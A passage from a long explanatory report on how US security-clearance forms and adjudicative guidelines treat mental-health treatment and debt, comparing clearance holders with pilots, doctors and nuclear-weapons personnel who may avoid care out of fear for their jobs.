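The 2010 revision kept these exemptions and added more questions. It also took the printed form from 17 pages to 121.

By then, Henderson writes, many agencies routinely declined to give interim clearances to applicants who had listed any mental-health treatment, and did not count this as a denial. In a September 2012 memo (Department of Defense, 2012), the Defense Secretary prohibited refusing an interim clearance solely because of counselling. He also barred security managers, commanders and supervisors from questioning applicants about counselling they had listed. An investigator could still contact the clinician, but had to start by asking whether the patient had a condition that could impair judgment, reliability or the ability to protect secrets. If the clinician said no, the questions had to stop. The department's 2009 guidance had told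 staff to expect questions about the length, reasons and outcome of their counselling.

Our analyst would still have answered "yes" after this memo, but his answer should have caused him much less trouble. Henderson thought the memo removed the biggest problem for applicants who had received counselling. But the memo applied only to the Defense Department, and applicants had to trust officials to follow it.

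In April 2013 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told victims of sexual assault to answer "no" to Question 21 on the clearance form if their counselling was strictly related to the assault. He intended this as a temporary measure while officials rewrote the whole question. The Office of Personnel Management's *Revised Instructions for Completing Question 21, Standard Form 86* (2013) put the new instruction on applicants' screens. Clapper also ordered agencies to train all their staff on it.

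### The 2016 rewrite

The rewrite took more than three years, largely because it was hard to find wording that would identify risky conditions without asking about counselling. OPM's first draft asked whether applicants had had a condition that would worry "an objective observer". Its second asked whether a condition had adversely affected their judgment. Henderson objected in ClearanceJobs that someone with impaired judgment may be unable to assess it, and that nobody can hold an applicant to account for an opinion.

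The Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, proposed more objective questions in a 2015 report. According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2015), PERSEREC concluded that the existing question singled out too many people who posed no unacceptable risk and probably missed others who did. It also thought the wording might discourage applicants from getting care. It recommended asking only about seven diagnoses and about hospital stays in the past seven years. Later that year, the Defense Department conceded in *Worried about Security Question 21*, a post for service members, that the question could perpetuate stigma.

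The version that Clapper approved in November 2016 combined both approaches. Jones, in *SF-86 Section 21*, sets out its five questions, which cover:

- a court or agency finding of mental incompetence
- an order from a court or agency to consult a mental-health professional
- any hospital stay for a mental-health condition
- any of seven diagnoses, namely bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, three other psychotic disorders and two personality disorders (antisocial and borderline)
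- a condition that "substantially adversely affects" the applicant's judgment, reliability or trustworthiness

The seven diagnoses are essentially PERSEREC's and do not include depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. The last question is close to OPM's second draft. A note on the form tells people to answer "no" if their judgment is not substantially affected, even if they have a condition that needs treatment, so the analyst can finally answer "no".

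The 2016 form is easier on many people with common conditions, but it is stricter for a smaller group who had a serious episode long ago. Suppose the analyst's sister spent a week in a psychiatric hospital twelve years ago, by choice, and has had no treatment since. Under the 2008 question she could have answered "no", because it went back only seven years. The 2016 question covers any such stay in her life, so she must now answer "yes".

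OPM and Clapper also did not follow PERSEREC's advice to leave the treating clinician out of the clearance process. PERSEREC had argued that treating patients and judging their fitness for a job are incompatible roles, and that a different professional should do any assessment. Applicants who answer "yes" must still sign a medical release that lets their clinician tell an investigator whether they have a condition that could impair their judgment, how serious and long-lasting it is, the prognosis, and when treatment took place. According to Jones, the release lasts up to a year and also covers continuous vetting. Patients who know this may tell a therapist less, even after deciding to seek care.

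### What Guideline I says

A "yes" on the form only starts an inquiry. Adjudicators then apply Guideline I of *SEAD 4*, the 2017 directive that sets the adjudicative guidelines. Five things can raise a concern:

- behaviour that suggests a psychological condition and casts doubt on someone's judgment or reliability, such as self-harm, paranoia or violence
- a qualified professional's opinion that a condition may impair judgment or reliability
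- a stay in hospital, whether voluntary or involuntary
- failure to follow prescribed treatment for a diagnosed condition that may impair judgment or reliability
- pathological gambling

Adjudicators can have a concern about someone without a diagnosis, but they should consult a mental-health professional employed or approved by the government. They may not judge anyone unfavourably solely for receiving counselling.

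Voluntary treatment counts in a person's favour once a concern exists. Suppose the analyst's depression had become so bad that he behaved erratically at work. Adjudicators could treat the concern as mitigated if he then chose to enter treatment, his condition was treatable and a professional gave him a good prognosis. They could do the same if his condition was easily controlled and he had kept to his treatment plan. Other grounds for mitigation are a recent opinion from a government-approved professional that the condition is under control and unlikely to return, evidence that it was temporary and has passed, and the absence of any current problem.

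Three of the five concerns (the professional's opinion, the hospital stay and the failure to follow treatment) normally arise only after someone has seen a clinician. A wary employee could see this as a reason to avoid care, but it is usually a poor one, because untreated illness can produce the behaviour that raises the first concern. Without a clinician, she would also have trouble showing that she had dealt with the illness.

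The risk is more real for someone considering a hospital stay. Jones points out that DCSA's FAQ mentions only involuntary stays, but the directive, which takes precedence, also covers voluntary ones. A suicidal employee deciding whether to check herself in could easily have read only the FAQ. Her stay would raise a security concern, although adjudicators could well decide in her favour after treatment.

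Adjudicators do sometimes grant a clearance despite a concern under Guideline I, which covers psychological conditions, but the process can take years. DOHA, the Defense Department's hearings office, describes a man who applied in May 2018 and received formal notice of a Guideline I concern in July 2022. He provided enough evidence to mitigate the concern and got his clearance. His case may have been unusually slow.

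Lying about treatment is far riskier for a clearance holder or applicant than receiving it. A separate guideline on personal conduct covers deliberate omissions from security questionnaires, and knowingly falsifying the SF-86 is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. Someone who concealed information can still improve their case by correcting the record promptly, before investigators confront them.

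The rewritten form mostly changed what people had to disclose. It had little effect on what adjudicators would do with that information, because the standard they applied barely changed. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) states that the new directive did not differ substantively from the old guidelines and that the department did not expect it to change decisions. A presidential order had already protected counselling in 1995.

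That could still greatly affect whether someone seeks help. Suppose the analyst has the same benefit of 10 and possible loss of 400 as the engineer, so he seeks treatment only if he thinks the risk to his job is below 2.5%. Under the old form, the security office was certain to learn of his treatment if his next questionnaire came within seven years. If he thought he had a 5% chance of losing his job once the office knew, he did not seek it. If he now puts the chance of discovery at 20%, the overall risk falls to 1% and he seeks treatment, even if he trusts adjudicators no more than before.

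### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Hardly anyone has yet used the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, the government's replacement for the SF-86. Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024) reports that the White House budget office approved it in November 2023. The new form merges the SF-86 with the forms for less sensitive jobs and limits many of the mental-health questions to the past five years. The analyst's sister, whose hospital stay was twelve years ago, should be able to answer "no" again.

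According to ClearanceJobs, the first completed copies of the new questionnaire arrived in early 2026. In April, DCSA began rolling it out internally for the updates that people in continuous vetting submit every five years. The Performance Accountability Council counted just over 300 completed questionnaires in the quarter to June, and it aims to have the new form used in every kind of case by September 2027. DCSA accepts either the new form or the SF-86 for contractors' five-year updates. In July 2026, OPM proposed renewing the SF-86 without substantive change, so nearly all applicants still answer the 2016 questions.

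The guidelines do not appear to have been revised since 2017 either. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, names the 2017 directive as the standard that adjudicators apply. An Energy Department judge was still citing Guideline I in July 2026, in *PSH-26-0116* (2026), a DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals decision that also involved personal conduct and the handling of protected information.

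### Did more people seek care?

The first official assessment came in November 2009, nineteen months after the first exemptions took effect. Two senior defence officials wrote that civilian staff and troops "still sometimes avoid or delay" care because they feared losing their clearances. They gave no figures, so the fear might have become much less common since the exemptions began.

Worry about a clearance was almost as common in Ho and colleagues' 2016 survey (41.9%) as in RAND's (43.6%), which dates from about the time of the 2008 exemptions. These figures do not show whether eight years of exemptions and memos had much effect, because the surveys used different questions and sampled different groups. Both surveys also took place before anyone had filled in the rewritten form.

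Other figures are also hard to interpret. According to a Psychological Health Center of Excellence sheet (2020), a 2018 publication found that 24% of troops with symptoms went without treatment because of their clearance. That was too early to reflect several years of experience with the new form. Leidos's 2023 survey came well after the change, and the 15% who had avoided care are good evidence that the fear persisted. Without an earlier survey of similar people, however, we can't tell whether that share was higher or lower before the change.

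Clearance records also cannot show whether more people sought care. Psychological concerns came up in 1.8% to 2.0% of adjudicators' actions in all three of DCSA's published counts. Even a sharp drop would be ambiguous, because people stopped having to report most counselling in 2016, so reports of treatment could easily fall while treatment increased.

PERSEREC's 2015 report is the closest to official research on the question itself, but it examined the old wording and recommended a new one, so it could not test the revised form. Some people probably did seek care because of the changes, since truthfully answering "no" is less frightening than answering "yes" and naming a therapist. There is no good basis for estimating how many.

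### Why a new rule may not reach people

A new rule can affect only the people who hear about it and believe it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of every 1,000 cleared workers who need care, 150 don't seek it because they fear for their clearance. If a third of those 150 have heard that the question changed, and half of those 50 believe it, at most 25 more people will seek care.

People have often had to wait for the new wording. In 2008, the department attached the revised question to the cover of its paper forms until the old stock ran out. The next change took longer. OPM's *Revised Standard Form 86 Implementation* (2017) records that the new form became available in July 2017, eight months after Clapper approved it, and that OPM would accept the old one until the end of that year. An applicant could therefore still have reported ordinary counselling thirteen months after the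 government decided to stop asking about it.

Those who already held clearances waited even longer to see the new questions. Sean Bigley, the former clearance lawyer, wrote in ClearanceJobs four years after the rewrite that many of them were only then seeing them, because their periodic reviews had just come due. People make decisions about care between forms, probably based on what they remember of the last one.

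Some of those who did see the new form found it worrying. Someone could truthfully answer "yes" in 2014 and "no" in 2019, but the answers would look contradictory, and OPM warns on the form that officials may compare answers with earlier ones. Bigley reassured readers that the government knows the form has changed. Lindy Kyzer of ClearanceJobs had doubted from the start that the new wording would calm people who had ever had treatment. Her readers often asked what to report if they disagreed with a diagnosis or had refused treatment, and the new questions did not make this much clearer.

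In 2023 Bigley reported in ClearanceJobs that his office regularly saw outdated mental-health questions on the pre-screening forms of federal agencies and contractors. Applicants who answer truthfully disclose private information that the SF-86 no longer requires and may lose the job offer, while those who leave it out risk being accused of lying. Bigley suggested pointing out that the form was out of date, but admitted that this might annoy the employer. Some intelligence agencies and military specialities also carry out extra mental-health screening, so applicants who answer "no" on the SF-86 may still face questions about their mental health.

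Official guidance has been out of date too. Military Health System's *Security Clearances and Psychological Health Care*, an undated page, describes the old seven-year question about counselling. HPRC's *Security clearances and mental health part 2*, from a health-information service for the military, says that the 2016 changes have not yet taken effect. DLA Intelligence's *Mental Health Awareness*, an article for defence staff, says that Question 21 asks whether they have received mental-health treatment. The article mentions DCSA, which took that name in 2019, so it was written at least two years after OPM dropped that question. All three aim to encourage people to get help, but they could leave an anxious reader believing that she must report every visit to a therapist.

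### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could still measure the effect of the 2016 form if the Defense Department let them link clearance status to health records. They would compare cleared staff with uncleared staff in similar jobs, before and after the change, and count first visits to both civilian and military clinicians. Suppose first visits rose from 60 to 75 a year per 1,000 cleared staff, and from 80 to 88 per 1,000 uncleared staff. Because the form never applied to uncleared staff, their increase of 8 estimates how much visits would have risen among cleared staff anyway. Subtracting it from the cleared staff's increase of 15 leaves an estimated effect of 7 extra first visits a year per 1,000.

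This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, so researchers would need data from several earlier years to see whether their trends had been parallel. Marital and grief counselling offer another check because they had been exempt since 2008, so the 2016 form should have made little difference to them. However, the old exemptions gave patients a reason to describe depression as grief. Once that reason disappeared, recorded depression could have risen and recorded grief fallen even if no more people sought help, so the main measure should be total visits.

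A randomised trial would give a clearer answer about whether information helps. DCSA could randomly choose half of its security offices to send staff a page listing the current questions and stating plainly who does not have to report counselling. The other half would send it a year later. Researchers would compare the two groups' first visits to a therapist during that year, and ask staff in both groups how likely they thought they were to lose a clearance. The health provider would have to keep the individual records and release only totals, because letting security officers see who had visited a therapist would itself make staff fear for their clearances.

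The trial would need about 19,000 people in each half to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 67 first visits per 1,000. Assigning whole offices together would raise that number. Few single contractors have that many cleared staff, but the Defense Department has far more.

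## What happens in other jobs where health is checked again and again?

Pilots, doctors and the troops who handle nuclear weapons must repeatedly show that they are fit to work, and some people in each group avoid or fear seeking care as a result. The evidence on doctors is the most useful for identifying causes, because American states ask them different questions about mental health. Doctors in states with broad questions are somewhat more reluctant to seek care, which suggests that the wording matters but that most of the reluctance has other causes.

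### Pilots

American pilots have to keep renewing a medical certificate to fly. A doctor called an aviation medical examiner takes the pilot's history and either issues the certificate or defers the decision to the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Pilots with certain conditions need individual permission from the FAA, called a "special issuance".

William Hoffman of the University of North Dakota and his colleagues surveyed more than 3,700 US pilots online between late 2019 and mid-2021. About 56% said they had avoided health care in some way because they feared losing their certificate. According to Practical Neurology's *Airline Pilots May Hide Medical Problems According to New Research Study*, 26.8% had misstated or withheld information on a health questionnaire, and 7% had not disclosed a prescription medicine. *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* reports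 that 72% of the 264 military pilots who responded had avoided care, and that about a third had flown with a new symptom they thought needed a doctor's attention.

These surveys are more informative than most surveys on clearances because pilots reported what they had done, not what might put them off. Pilots also had little reason to make up such admissions. But the researchers recruited through pilots' social media channels and Air Force clinics, and pilots with a grievance against the medical system were probably more likely to respond. The questions covered every kind of health problem. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents did not fly for a living, so many of them were protecting a hobby rather than a job. More than half of the military pilots had sought informal medical care, which could mean asking a friend who is a doctor, so some of those who avoided the official route still got advice.

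In *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, a survey of 1,220 pilots, 28.3% did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms because they feared losing their certificate. If a procedure guaranteed that their career would not suffer, 54% would report symptoms. The other 46% did not say they would, so fear of losing the certificate cannot be the only obstacle. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a review of the research, describes a professional culture of self-reliance in which pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about their colleagues'.

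### Pilots rarely lose the certificate, but many have to wait

The FAA tells pilots much the same thing that DCSA tells clearance holders. Its *Pilot Mental Fitness* page says that only about 0.1% of applicants who disclose health issues are denied a certificate. *Fact Checking Medical Myths in Aviation*, also from the FAA, gives 0.1% to 0.2% and says this counts only applicants who complete the process, so it leaves out pilots who run out of money or patience partway through.

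A different FAA count is about ten times higher. In *How common are denials for third-class airman medical certificates?*, the Federal Air Surgeon reports 2,000 to 2,500 denials a year among roughly 135,000 to 140,000 applications for the certificate that private pilots use, or 1.4% to 1.9%. Most of the denied applicants had not supplied enough information. Some had probably forgotten a form, but others may have given up when the FAA asked for more tests.

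Most pilots with a mental-health diagnosis are more at risk of a long wait than of being denied a certificate. According to the FAA, examiners initially defer around 20% of these cases, and the pilot cannot fly until the agency decides. The vast majority then get their certificates, though the FAA admits that the process can take a lot of time and money.

Suppose a pilot faces the same choice as the engineer, with a benefit of 10 from treatment and a loss of 400 if her career ends. A 0.2% chance of final denial gives an expected loss of only 0.8. But if she counts several months on the ground as a loss of 60, a 20% chance of that adds another 12. The total expected loss of 12.8 exceeds the benefit, so she stays away from the psychologist even if she fully believes the FAA's reassurance about denials.

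Pilots already in treatment can also have a reason not to change it. Reuters reports in *Senate approves mental health legislation for pilots, air traffic controllers*, published by KSL, that the FAA can ground a pilot for three months after a change of antidepressant or dose. A pilot whose medicine is only partly working may put up with it to keep flying.

### Changes to the rules for pilots

Pilots' mental health drew new attention in late 2023, when prosecutors charged an off-duty Alaska Airlines pilot with trying to disable a jet's engines in flight. He told police he was having a nervous breakdown. That December the FAA set up a committee to find out what stops pilots and air traffic controllers from disclosing mental-health problems.

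The committee delivered its *Mental Health & Aviation Medical Clearances Aviation Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2024) on 1 April 2024. NBAA (2024), the trade association for business aviation, lists culture, trust, fear, stigma and a lack of knowledge among the possible barriers. According to *FAA publishes mental health recommendations*, from the private pilots' association AOPA, the report makes 24 recommendations, including a way to disclose conditions without punishment and wider use of peer support. Another, reported in Bloomberg Government's *FAA Pushed to Fix Mental Health Barriers for Pilots, Controllers* (2024), was to let pilots have therapy without disclosing it.

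The FAA has mostly made its existing process faster. AOPA's *FAA updates mental health certification guidance* describes an early step, which let examiners certify pilots with up to two past diagnoses of uncomplicated anxiety, depression or related conditions without sending the case to the FAA. Among other requirements, the pilot must have taken no mental-health medication for two years. In 2026 the agency added guidance that encourages pilots to have therapy, but AVweb's *FAA Adds Mental Health Counseling Guidance To AME Guide* reports that the underlying certification rules stayed the same.

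The FAA made a more useful change on 29 July 2026. Examiners can now renew certificates for many pilots with anxiety or depression once the FAA has approved them the first time (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals*). The FAA also stopped requiring a report from the chief pilot in most antidepressant cases. Not having to involve a senior colleague may matter as much to pilots as the shorter wait. To reduce the backlog, the agency has also increased its medical officers from 52 to 78 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Outlines Plans to Streamline Pilot Medical Certification*). But pilots who need a special issuance for the first time must still wait for the FAA, and this is the decision that someone considering treatment is likely to fear.

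Congress may require more of the FAA. In September 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act. The bill would give the FAA 18 months to update its medical regulations, and two years to adopt the committee's applicable recommendations or explain to Congress why it hasn't (Ryan, 2026, *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill*). The House passed its own version in 2025 but has to act again because the Senate amended the text, and it does not appear to have done so yet.

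Hoffman's survey closed in August 2021, before any of this, so its figures describe pilots under the older rules.

### Doctors

The state boards that license American doctors use different forms. Some boards ask only whether the doctor has a condition that impairs their work now. Other boards ask about past diagnoses or treatment, much as the SF-86 did before 2016.

In *Medical Licensure Questions and Physician Reluctance to Seek Care for Mental Health Conditions* (2017), Dyrbye, West and colleagues used these differences to test whether the questions deter doctors from seeking care. In 2016 they collected first-time application forms from all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and renewal forms from all but three. They classed a form as acceptable if it asked only about current impairment or did not mention mental health. About a third of states met this standard on both forms. They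 then matched the forms to a 2014 survey of 5,829 doctors. Nearly 40% said they would be reluctant to seek formal treatment for a mental-health condition because it might affect their licence.

The odds of being reluctant were 21% higher where neither form met the standard than where both did, with a plausible range of 7% to 37%. The American Medical Association's news article *Medical boards probe mental health; doctors pause in getting help* reported this as "20 percent likelier", and *Doctors may fear losing their license for seeking mental health care* (Cohen, 2017) reported it as "at least 20 percent". Both confuse odds with probabilities. If 37% of doctors are reluctant where both forms meet the standard, the odds are 37 to 63, or 0.59. Raising those odds by 21% gives 0.71, which corresponds to 41.5% of doctors. That is an increase of about four and a half percentage points, with a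 plausible range from under two points to nearly eight, and makes doctors about 12% more likely to be reluctant where neither form meets the standard.

This comparison is better evidence about causes than a survey that only asks people what worries them. Dyrbye and colleagues classified the forms themselves, so doctors could not have created the gap just by citing their licence when they were really embarrassed. If medical culture were the whole explanation, and it was much the same everywhere, doctors would have been equally reluctant to seek help whatever their board asked.

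States differ in other ways, though. Dyrbye singled out Washington, Wisconsin, Michigan and New York for their appropriate questions and Minnesota, Texas and Georgia for their broad ones, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Studies link MDs mental health with licensing fears*. Seeing a therapist discreetly may be easier for a doctor in New York than for one in rural Texas. Boards that ask intrusive questions may also treat doctors who answer "yes" more harshly, and doctors could fear that treatment rather than the questions themselves. The comparison is effectively between 51 licensing authorities, so a few large states could account for much of the result.

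Other weaknesses could have made the gap look too small. The survey came about two years before the researchers collected the forms, so a board that rewrote its questions in between would be in the wrong group. Many doctors probably don't know what questions are on their form until they next fill it in. The survey also measured reluctance, not visits to a clinician, so it cannot show how many doctors went without care.

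A stronger test would survey doctors before and after a state changed its form and compare them with doctors in a state that changed nothing, just as uncleared staff could be the comparison group for the 2016 clearance form. If the true effect is a drop of four and a half points, each round of the survey would need about 1,800 doctors in the state that changed its form to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it, and more to compare the two states reliably. A small survey that found no improvement would therefore be weak evidence that the change had no effect.

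### People who handle nuclear weapons

The Personnel Reliability Program is meant to help US commanders judge whether people with access to nuclear weapons are fit for duty. Medical staff look for "potentially disqualifying information", and the person can be suspended from nuclear work until someone clears them.

In 2014, after a series of missteps in the nuclear forces, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered an internal and an external review. A retired general and a retired admiral led the external team, which visited 13 Navy and Air Force nuclear sites. In its report for the Department of Defense (2014), the team concluded that the programme was "enormously wasteful, harmful" and failed in its purpose.

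Much of the harm came from the way units handled medical appointments. Air Force and Navy units commonly suspended people for any appointment off base, including routine dental work and physiotherapy, and those people then had to return to the medical staff to be reinstated. Some bases required people to hand in their identity card or badge when they went to an appointment on base. An eye test could lead to a suspension because the drops might make the eyes sensitive to light.

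The team found that some people were skipping examinations and treatment they needed for conditions that clearly had no bearing on their reliability. These were often the most conscientious staff, who did not want to let their colleagues down by being unavailable, whereas pilots and doctors feared for their careers. On the scale used for the engineer, a dental check-up might be worth 2, and she might lose 3 from a day's suspension through missed work and favours owed. The suspension is certain, so she skips the dentist even though her career is in no danger. Small, predictable losses like this could discourage a lot of minor care without appearing in a count of people removed from their jobs.

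The programme also affected how honest people were. Anyone who wanted to get out of a tiring duty could say they were "stressed" and be suspended. Staff called this "playing the card". A commander who has heard this from people avoiding a night shift may be slow to believe someone who is really struggling. The team thought staff took the constant checks as a sign that their leaders did not trust them to report their own problems.

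The department's rules did not require most of these practices. Units had added them because inspectors searched years of records for mistakes, and a commander who suspended everyone could not be caught missing something. Commanders and the programme's own monitors thought stress from work, family or money was a far greater risk than a prescribed medicine, but inspectors concentrated on medical records. A clearance holder could face the same problem if a nervous security manager goes further than the guidelines require.

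The outside team listened to a great many people but did not count how many had skipped care, so its report shows that people did this but not how often. The internal review is classified, and its public version, the Department of Defense's *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review* (2014), calls the way units ran the programme "excessively risk-averse" but does not mention people avoiding treatment.

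The Air Force command in charge of missiles and bombers then stopped automatically suspending people before medical appointments, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD Air Force nuclear force reviews consistent with force improvement efforts*. GAO later confirmed that the department and the services had made the recommended changes to reduce the paperwork. Fewer suspensions probably made it easier to see a dentist, but this is a guess, because GAO checked only whether the services had carried out the recommendations.

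### How similar are these jobs to cleared work?

The most important difference is that illness in these jobs can itself endanger other people. A pilot who faints can crash, and a confused surgeon can injure a patient. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimated that pilots' unreported health problems were related to at least 5% of fatal accidents in 2015 in US general aviation, which excludes the airlines. An analyst with depression poses no comparable physical danger, so adjudicators have less reason to ask about her condition than the FAA has to ask about a pilot's.

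Strict health checks are easier to justify for pilots because a pilot's illness can endanger passengers. For the same reason, the checks can do more harm if they frighten a pilot into flying with an untreated illness.

The authorities also learn about care in different ways. Pilots generally have to disclose therapy to the FAA, and nuclear staff could be suspended just for having an appointment. Most clearance holders who see a therapist no longer have to report it. The share of clearance holders who avoid care is therefore probably lower than the 56% of pilots who did, although clearance holders who still believe the old rules apply may behave much like pilots.

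As with clearance holders, a single authority can stop these workers from doing the job they trained for, and they have to decide whether to seek care before they know how that authority will react.

Doctors provide the best evidence of what narrower questions can achieve. If clearance holders respond to wording as doctors seem to, and a similar share were reluctant to seek care before the 2016 rewrite, the rewrite would have reduced the number reluctant by about 45 people per 1,000, leaving about 370 per 1,000 still reluctant.

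## Does ongoing vetting make people hide money trouble?

Continuous vetting probably gives people less reason to hide an ordinary debt than periodic reviews did, because a credit check is likely to reveal a missed loan payment whether or not they mention it. Some people may still hide debts, and they have better grounds for worry than people who avoid therapy, since money problems are the most common reason for refusing a clearance. It is unclear how many people do this, because most of the evidence comes from denial counts, official advice and complaints about debt collectors. This evidence is much less direct than the surveys in which troops explained why they avoided mental-health care.

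### Why debt counts

Guideline F of the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) covers finances. It is based partly on the idea that someone who doesn't pay their debts may lack self-control or disregard rules, and might treat secrets the same way. Another concern is that people deep in debt are more likely to do something illegal for money. Debt can also be a sign of gambling, drinking or illness, and unexplained wealth is a concern because it may come from crime, including spying.

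Adjudicators can raise a concern about someone who can't or won't pay debts, has a history of missed payments, lives beyond their means, commits financial fraud or fails to file tax returns. Borrowing to gamble and hiding gambling losses also count. The guideline sets no disqualifying amount of debt, so a worker who owes $5,000 can't look up whether that would disqualify him.

Several things can mitigate the concern:

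- The problem was largely beyond the person's control (a lost job, a divorce, a medical emergency, identity theft) and they acted responsibly.
- They are getting financial counselling from a credible source, and the problem is clearly coming under control.
- They have started repaying in good faith and are keeping it up.
- They have reasonable grounds to dispute the debt, with documents to prove it.
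- They have made arrangements with the tax authority and are keeping to them.
- The trouble was long ago, or is unlikely to recur.

A worker whose pay stopped during a government shutdown or a pandemic could plausibly argue that the cause was beyond his control, but he would still have to show what he did about the bills. Hess (2019), the administrative judge in one contractor's case, found that the contractor's difficulties were largely beyond his control but denied the clearance because he had not acted reasonably in response.

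### A late car loan

Suppose a sergeant's wife loses her job and he falls $2,000 behind on a car loan after missing five monthly payments. The Department of War's *Financial Readiness Security Clearance Tool Kit* (2025) explains to troops that every military post is a national security position, so he needs at least Secret-level eligibility to stay in the service, even if he never sees a classified document.

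Once the debt is more than 120 days late, he has to report it. Lenders usually tell the credit bureaus about a late payment well before that, so DCSA could get an alert before he is required to report.

He does better if he goes to his security office in the third month and sees a free financial counsellor on his base. They work out that he can resume the normal payment and put a spare $250 a month towards the arrears, clearing them in eight months. Promising $500 a month would look better, but he would soon default, and the department tells counsellors to steer people away from plans they can't afford. He gets the lender's agreement in writing and keeps the receipts. If DCSA asks about the alert, these records give him most of his answer. Adjudicators can credit him for volunteering the information, getting help and repaying.

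If he instead says nothing and DCSA sends a formal inquiry through his security office, he has 30 days to respond. He can still agree to the same repayment plan, but adjudicators may wonder whether he would have done so without the alert, and his failure to report the debt is a second problem. Saying he intends to pay will not be enough, and it will not help that the lender has written off the loan or that it no longer appears on his credit report.

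Someone who ignores the inquiry may well lose his clearance. The department's sample revocation letter is addressed to a man with debts going back to 2017 who said he would respond and never did. A person whose clearance is revoked has 10 days to give notice of an appeal and 30 to submit it. If the appeal fails, his commander can ask DCSA to reconsider after a year.

Adjudicators can also approve someone with conditions when they think they can manage the specific risk. DCSA had issued 100 of these decisions by November 2024, nine months after they became available, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Report* (2024). That figure covers other concerns as well as debt.

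### How often money costs someone a clearance

In October 2017 the Defense Security Service, which later became DCSA, told Congress why contractors had been losing out on security clearances. The figures for finances and psychological conditions show nearly opposite patterns. The last row of the table below comes from ClearanceJobs.

| Cases | Citing finances | Citing psychological conditions |
|---|---|---|
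| 486 contractor denials, 2017 | 378 | 2 |
| 114 contractor suspensions, fiscal year 2017 | 6 | 11 |
| 2,502 issues in Defense Department appeals, 2018 | 1,224 | 4 |

Finances figured in 78% of the denials, though some of those cases also involved other concerns. Jones cautions in *Security Clearance Denial Rates* that this is a share of people denied, not of all applicants, and that everyone denied had earlier received an interim decision. More recently, ClearanceJobs counted 627 published appeals in 2025 and found that financial issues outnumbered all others combined.

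The suspensions matter more to someone who already has a clearance. Only 6 of the 114 suspensions involved money, which suggests that the agency seldom treated debt as an emergency and that a worker who admitted to a debt could usually keep working while officials investigated. For psychological conditions, suspensions outnumbered denials. The numbers are small and nine years old, but they fit the complaint that people with mental-health cases can lose access for months even when they win.

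Losing a clearance for any reason is uncommon. Jones reports that DCSA closed 836,461 cases in the 2021 fiscal year and denied or revoked eligibility in 1,810 of them, or about one in 460. Most of the closed cases probably involved people whose finances raised no concern, so this rate is a poor estimate of the risk for someone in debt. DCSA has published a count of actions that involved psychological conditions but does not appear to have published one for actions that involved money. Without that count, nobody can estimate the sergeant's odds of losing his clearance.

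He should at least check the facts in any formal notice he receives. The head of DOHA, the hearings office, told a committee that in a year his staff had reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons, covering every kind of concern, and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026).

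### How many problems had people already reported?

Financial matters made up 31.7% of alerts in the 2017 fiscal year, followed by drugs at 31.5% and crime at 27.3%, according to ClearanceJobs. The system covered about 1.1 million people then and has changed a good deal since. Slides from DCSA (2021) describe most of that year's contractor alerts as criminal or financial but don't give separate figures for the two.

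According to the same slides, there were 44,000 valid alerts about contractors, of which 19,000 were "actionable", and 43% were not previously known. The 43% probably refers to all 44,000 alerts, because 19,000 is 43% of 44,000 and the Performance Accountability Council uses "actionable" to mean not previously known. That would mean 19,000 alerts contained information new to the government and about 25,000 did not. ClearanceJobs' blog post *8,000 Continuous Vetting Alerts Were Not Reported Beforehand by Clearance Holders* applied the 43% to the 19,000 instead.

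The 19,000 cases were not necessarily concealment, because some people may not have known about the problem, and a debt that was only 60 days late did not yet need reporting. The other 25,000 were not all self-reported, since the council also counts a matter as known if a third party reported it. DCSA has not given the split for debt alone. GAO also reviewed clearance data that agencies send to ODNI and found more than 60% of it unreliable, which is another reason for caution.

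The 2017 letter to Congress shows that at least 151 of the 486 contractors who were denied clearance, or 31%, had failed to disclose something relevant. Those 151 were among 165 who had earlier received an interim clearance. The rate in that smaller group was 92%, but a high figure was almost guaranteed, because an applicant who listed serious debts would probably have been refused an interim clearance. The people who got one and later failed were therefore mostly those whose problems were not on the form. The letter does not show how many of the omissions were about money, and all of these people were applicants, not staff under continuous vetting.

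### What debt collectors do with the fear

Some debt collectors have used troops' fear of losing a security clearance to pressure them. Troops have told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer finance in the United States, that collectors threatened to tell their commander, get them demoted or have their clearance revoked. In *Are unpaid debts a military career-killer?*, the bureau counted more than 11,000 debt-collection complaints from troops, veterans and their families since July 2013. Holly Petraeus, who ran its office for servicemembers, told CBS News that many collectors knew what an unpaid debt could do to a military career and that some exploited this.

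The CFPB found that in 2015 servicemembers complained about debt collection at nearly twice the rate of other consumers, and that about 44% of their complaints concerned debts they believed they did not owe. The bureau does not say how many of the 11,000 complaints mentioned a clearance, so that total should not be used as a count of threats.

Debt collectors have no say over clearances, and in practice they can't contact a security manager about a debt. False threats break federal law, as does telling a third party about a debt without permission, according to the CFPB's *Servicemembers and debt collection*. Threatening someone's clearance works because the threat is partly true, since an unpaid debt can reach the credit bureaus, where the security office will see it. That might have taken years under periodic review, but continuous vetting shortens the wait, which could make a collector's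 threat more frightening.

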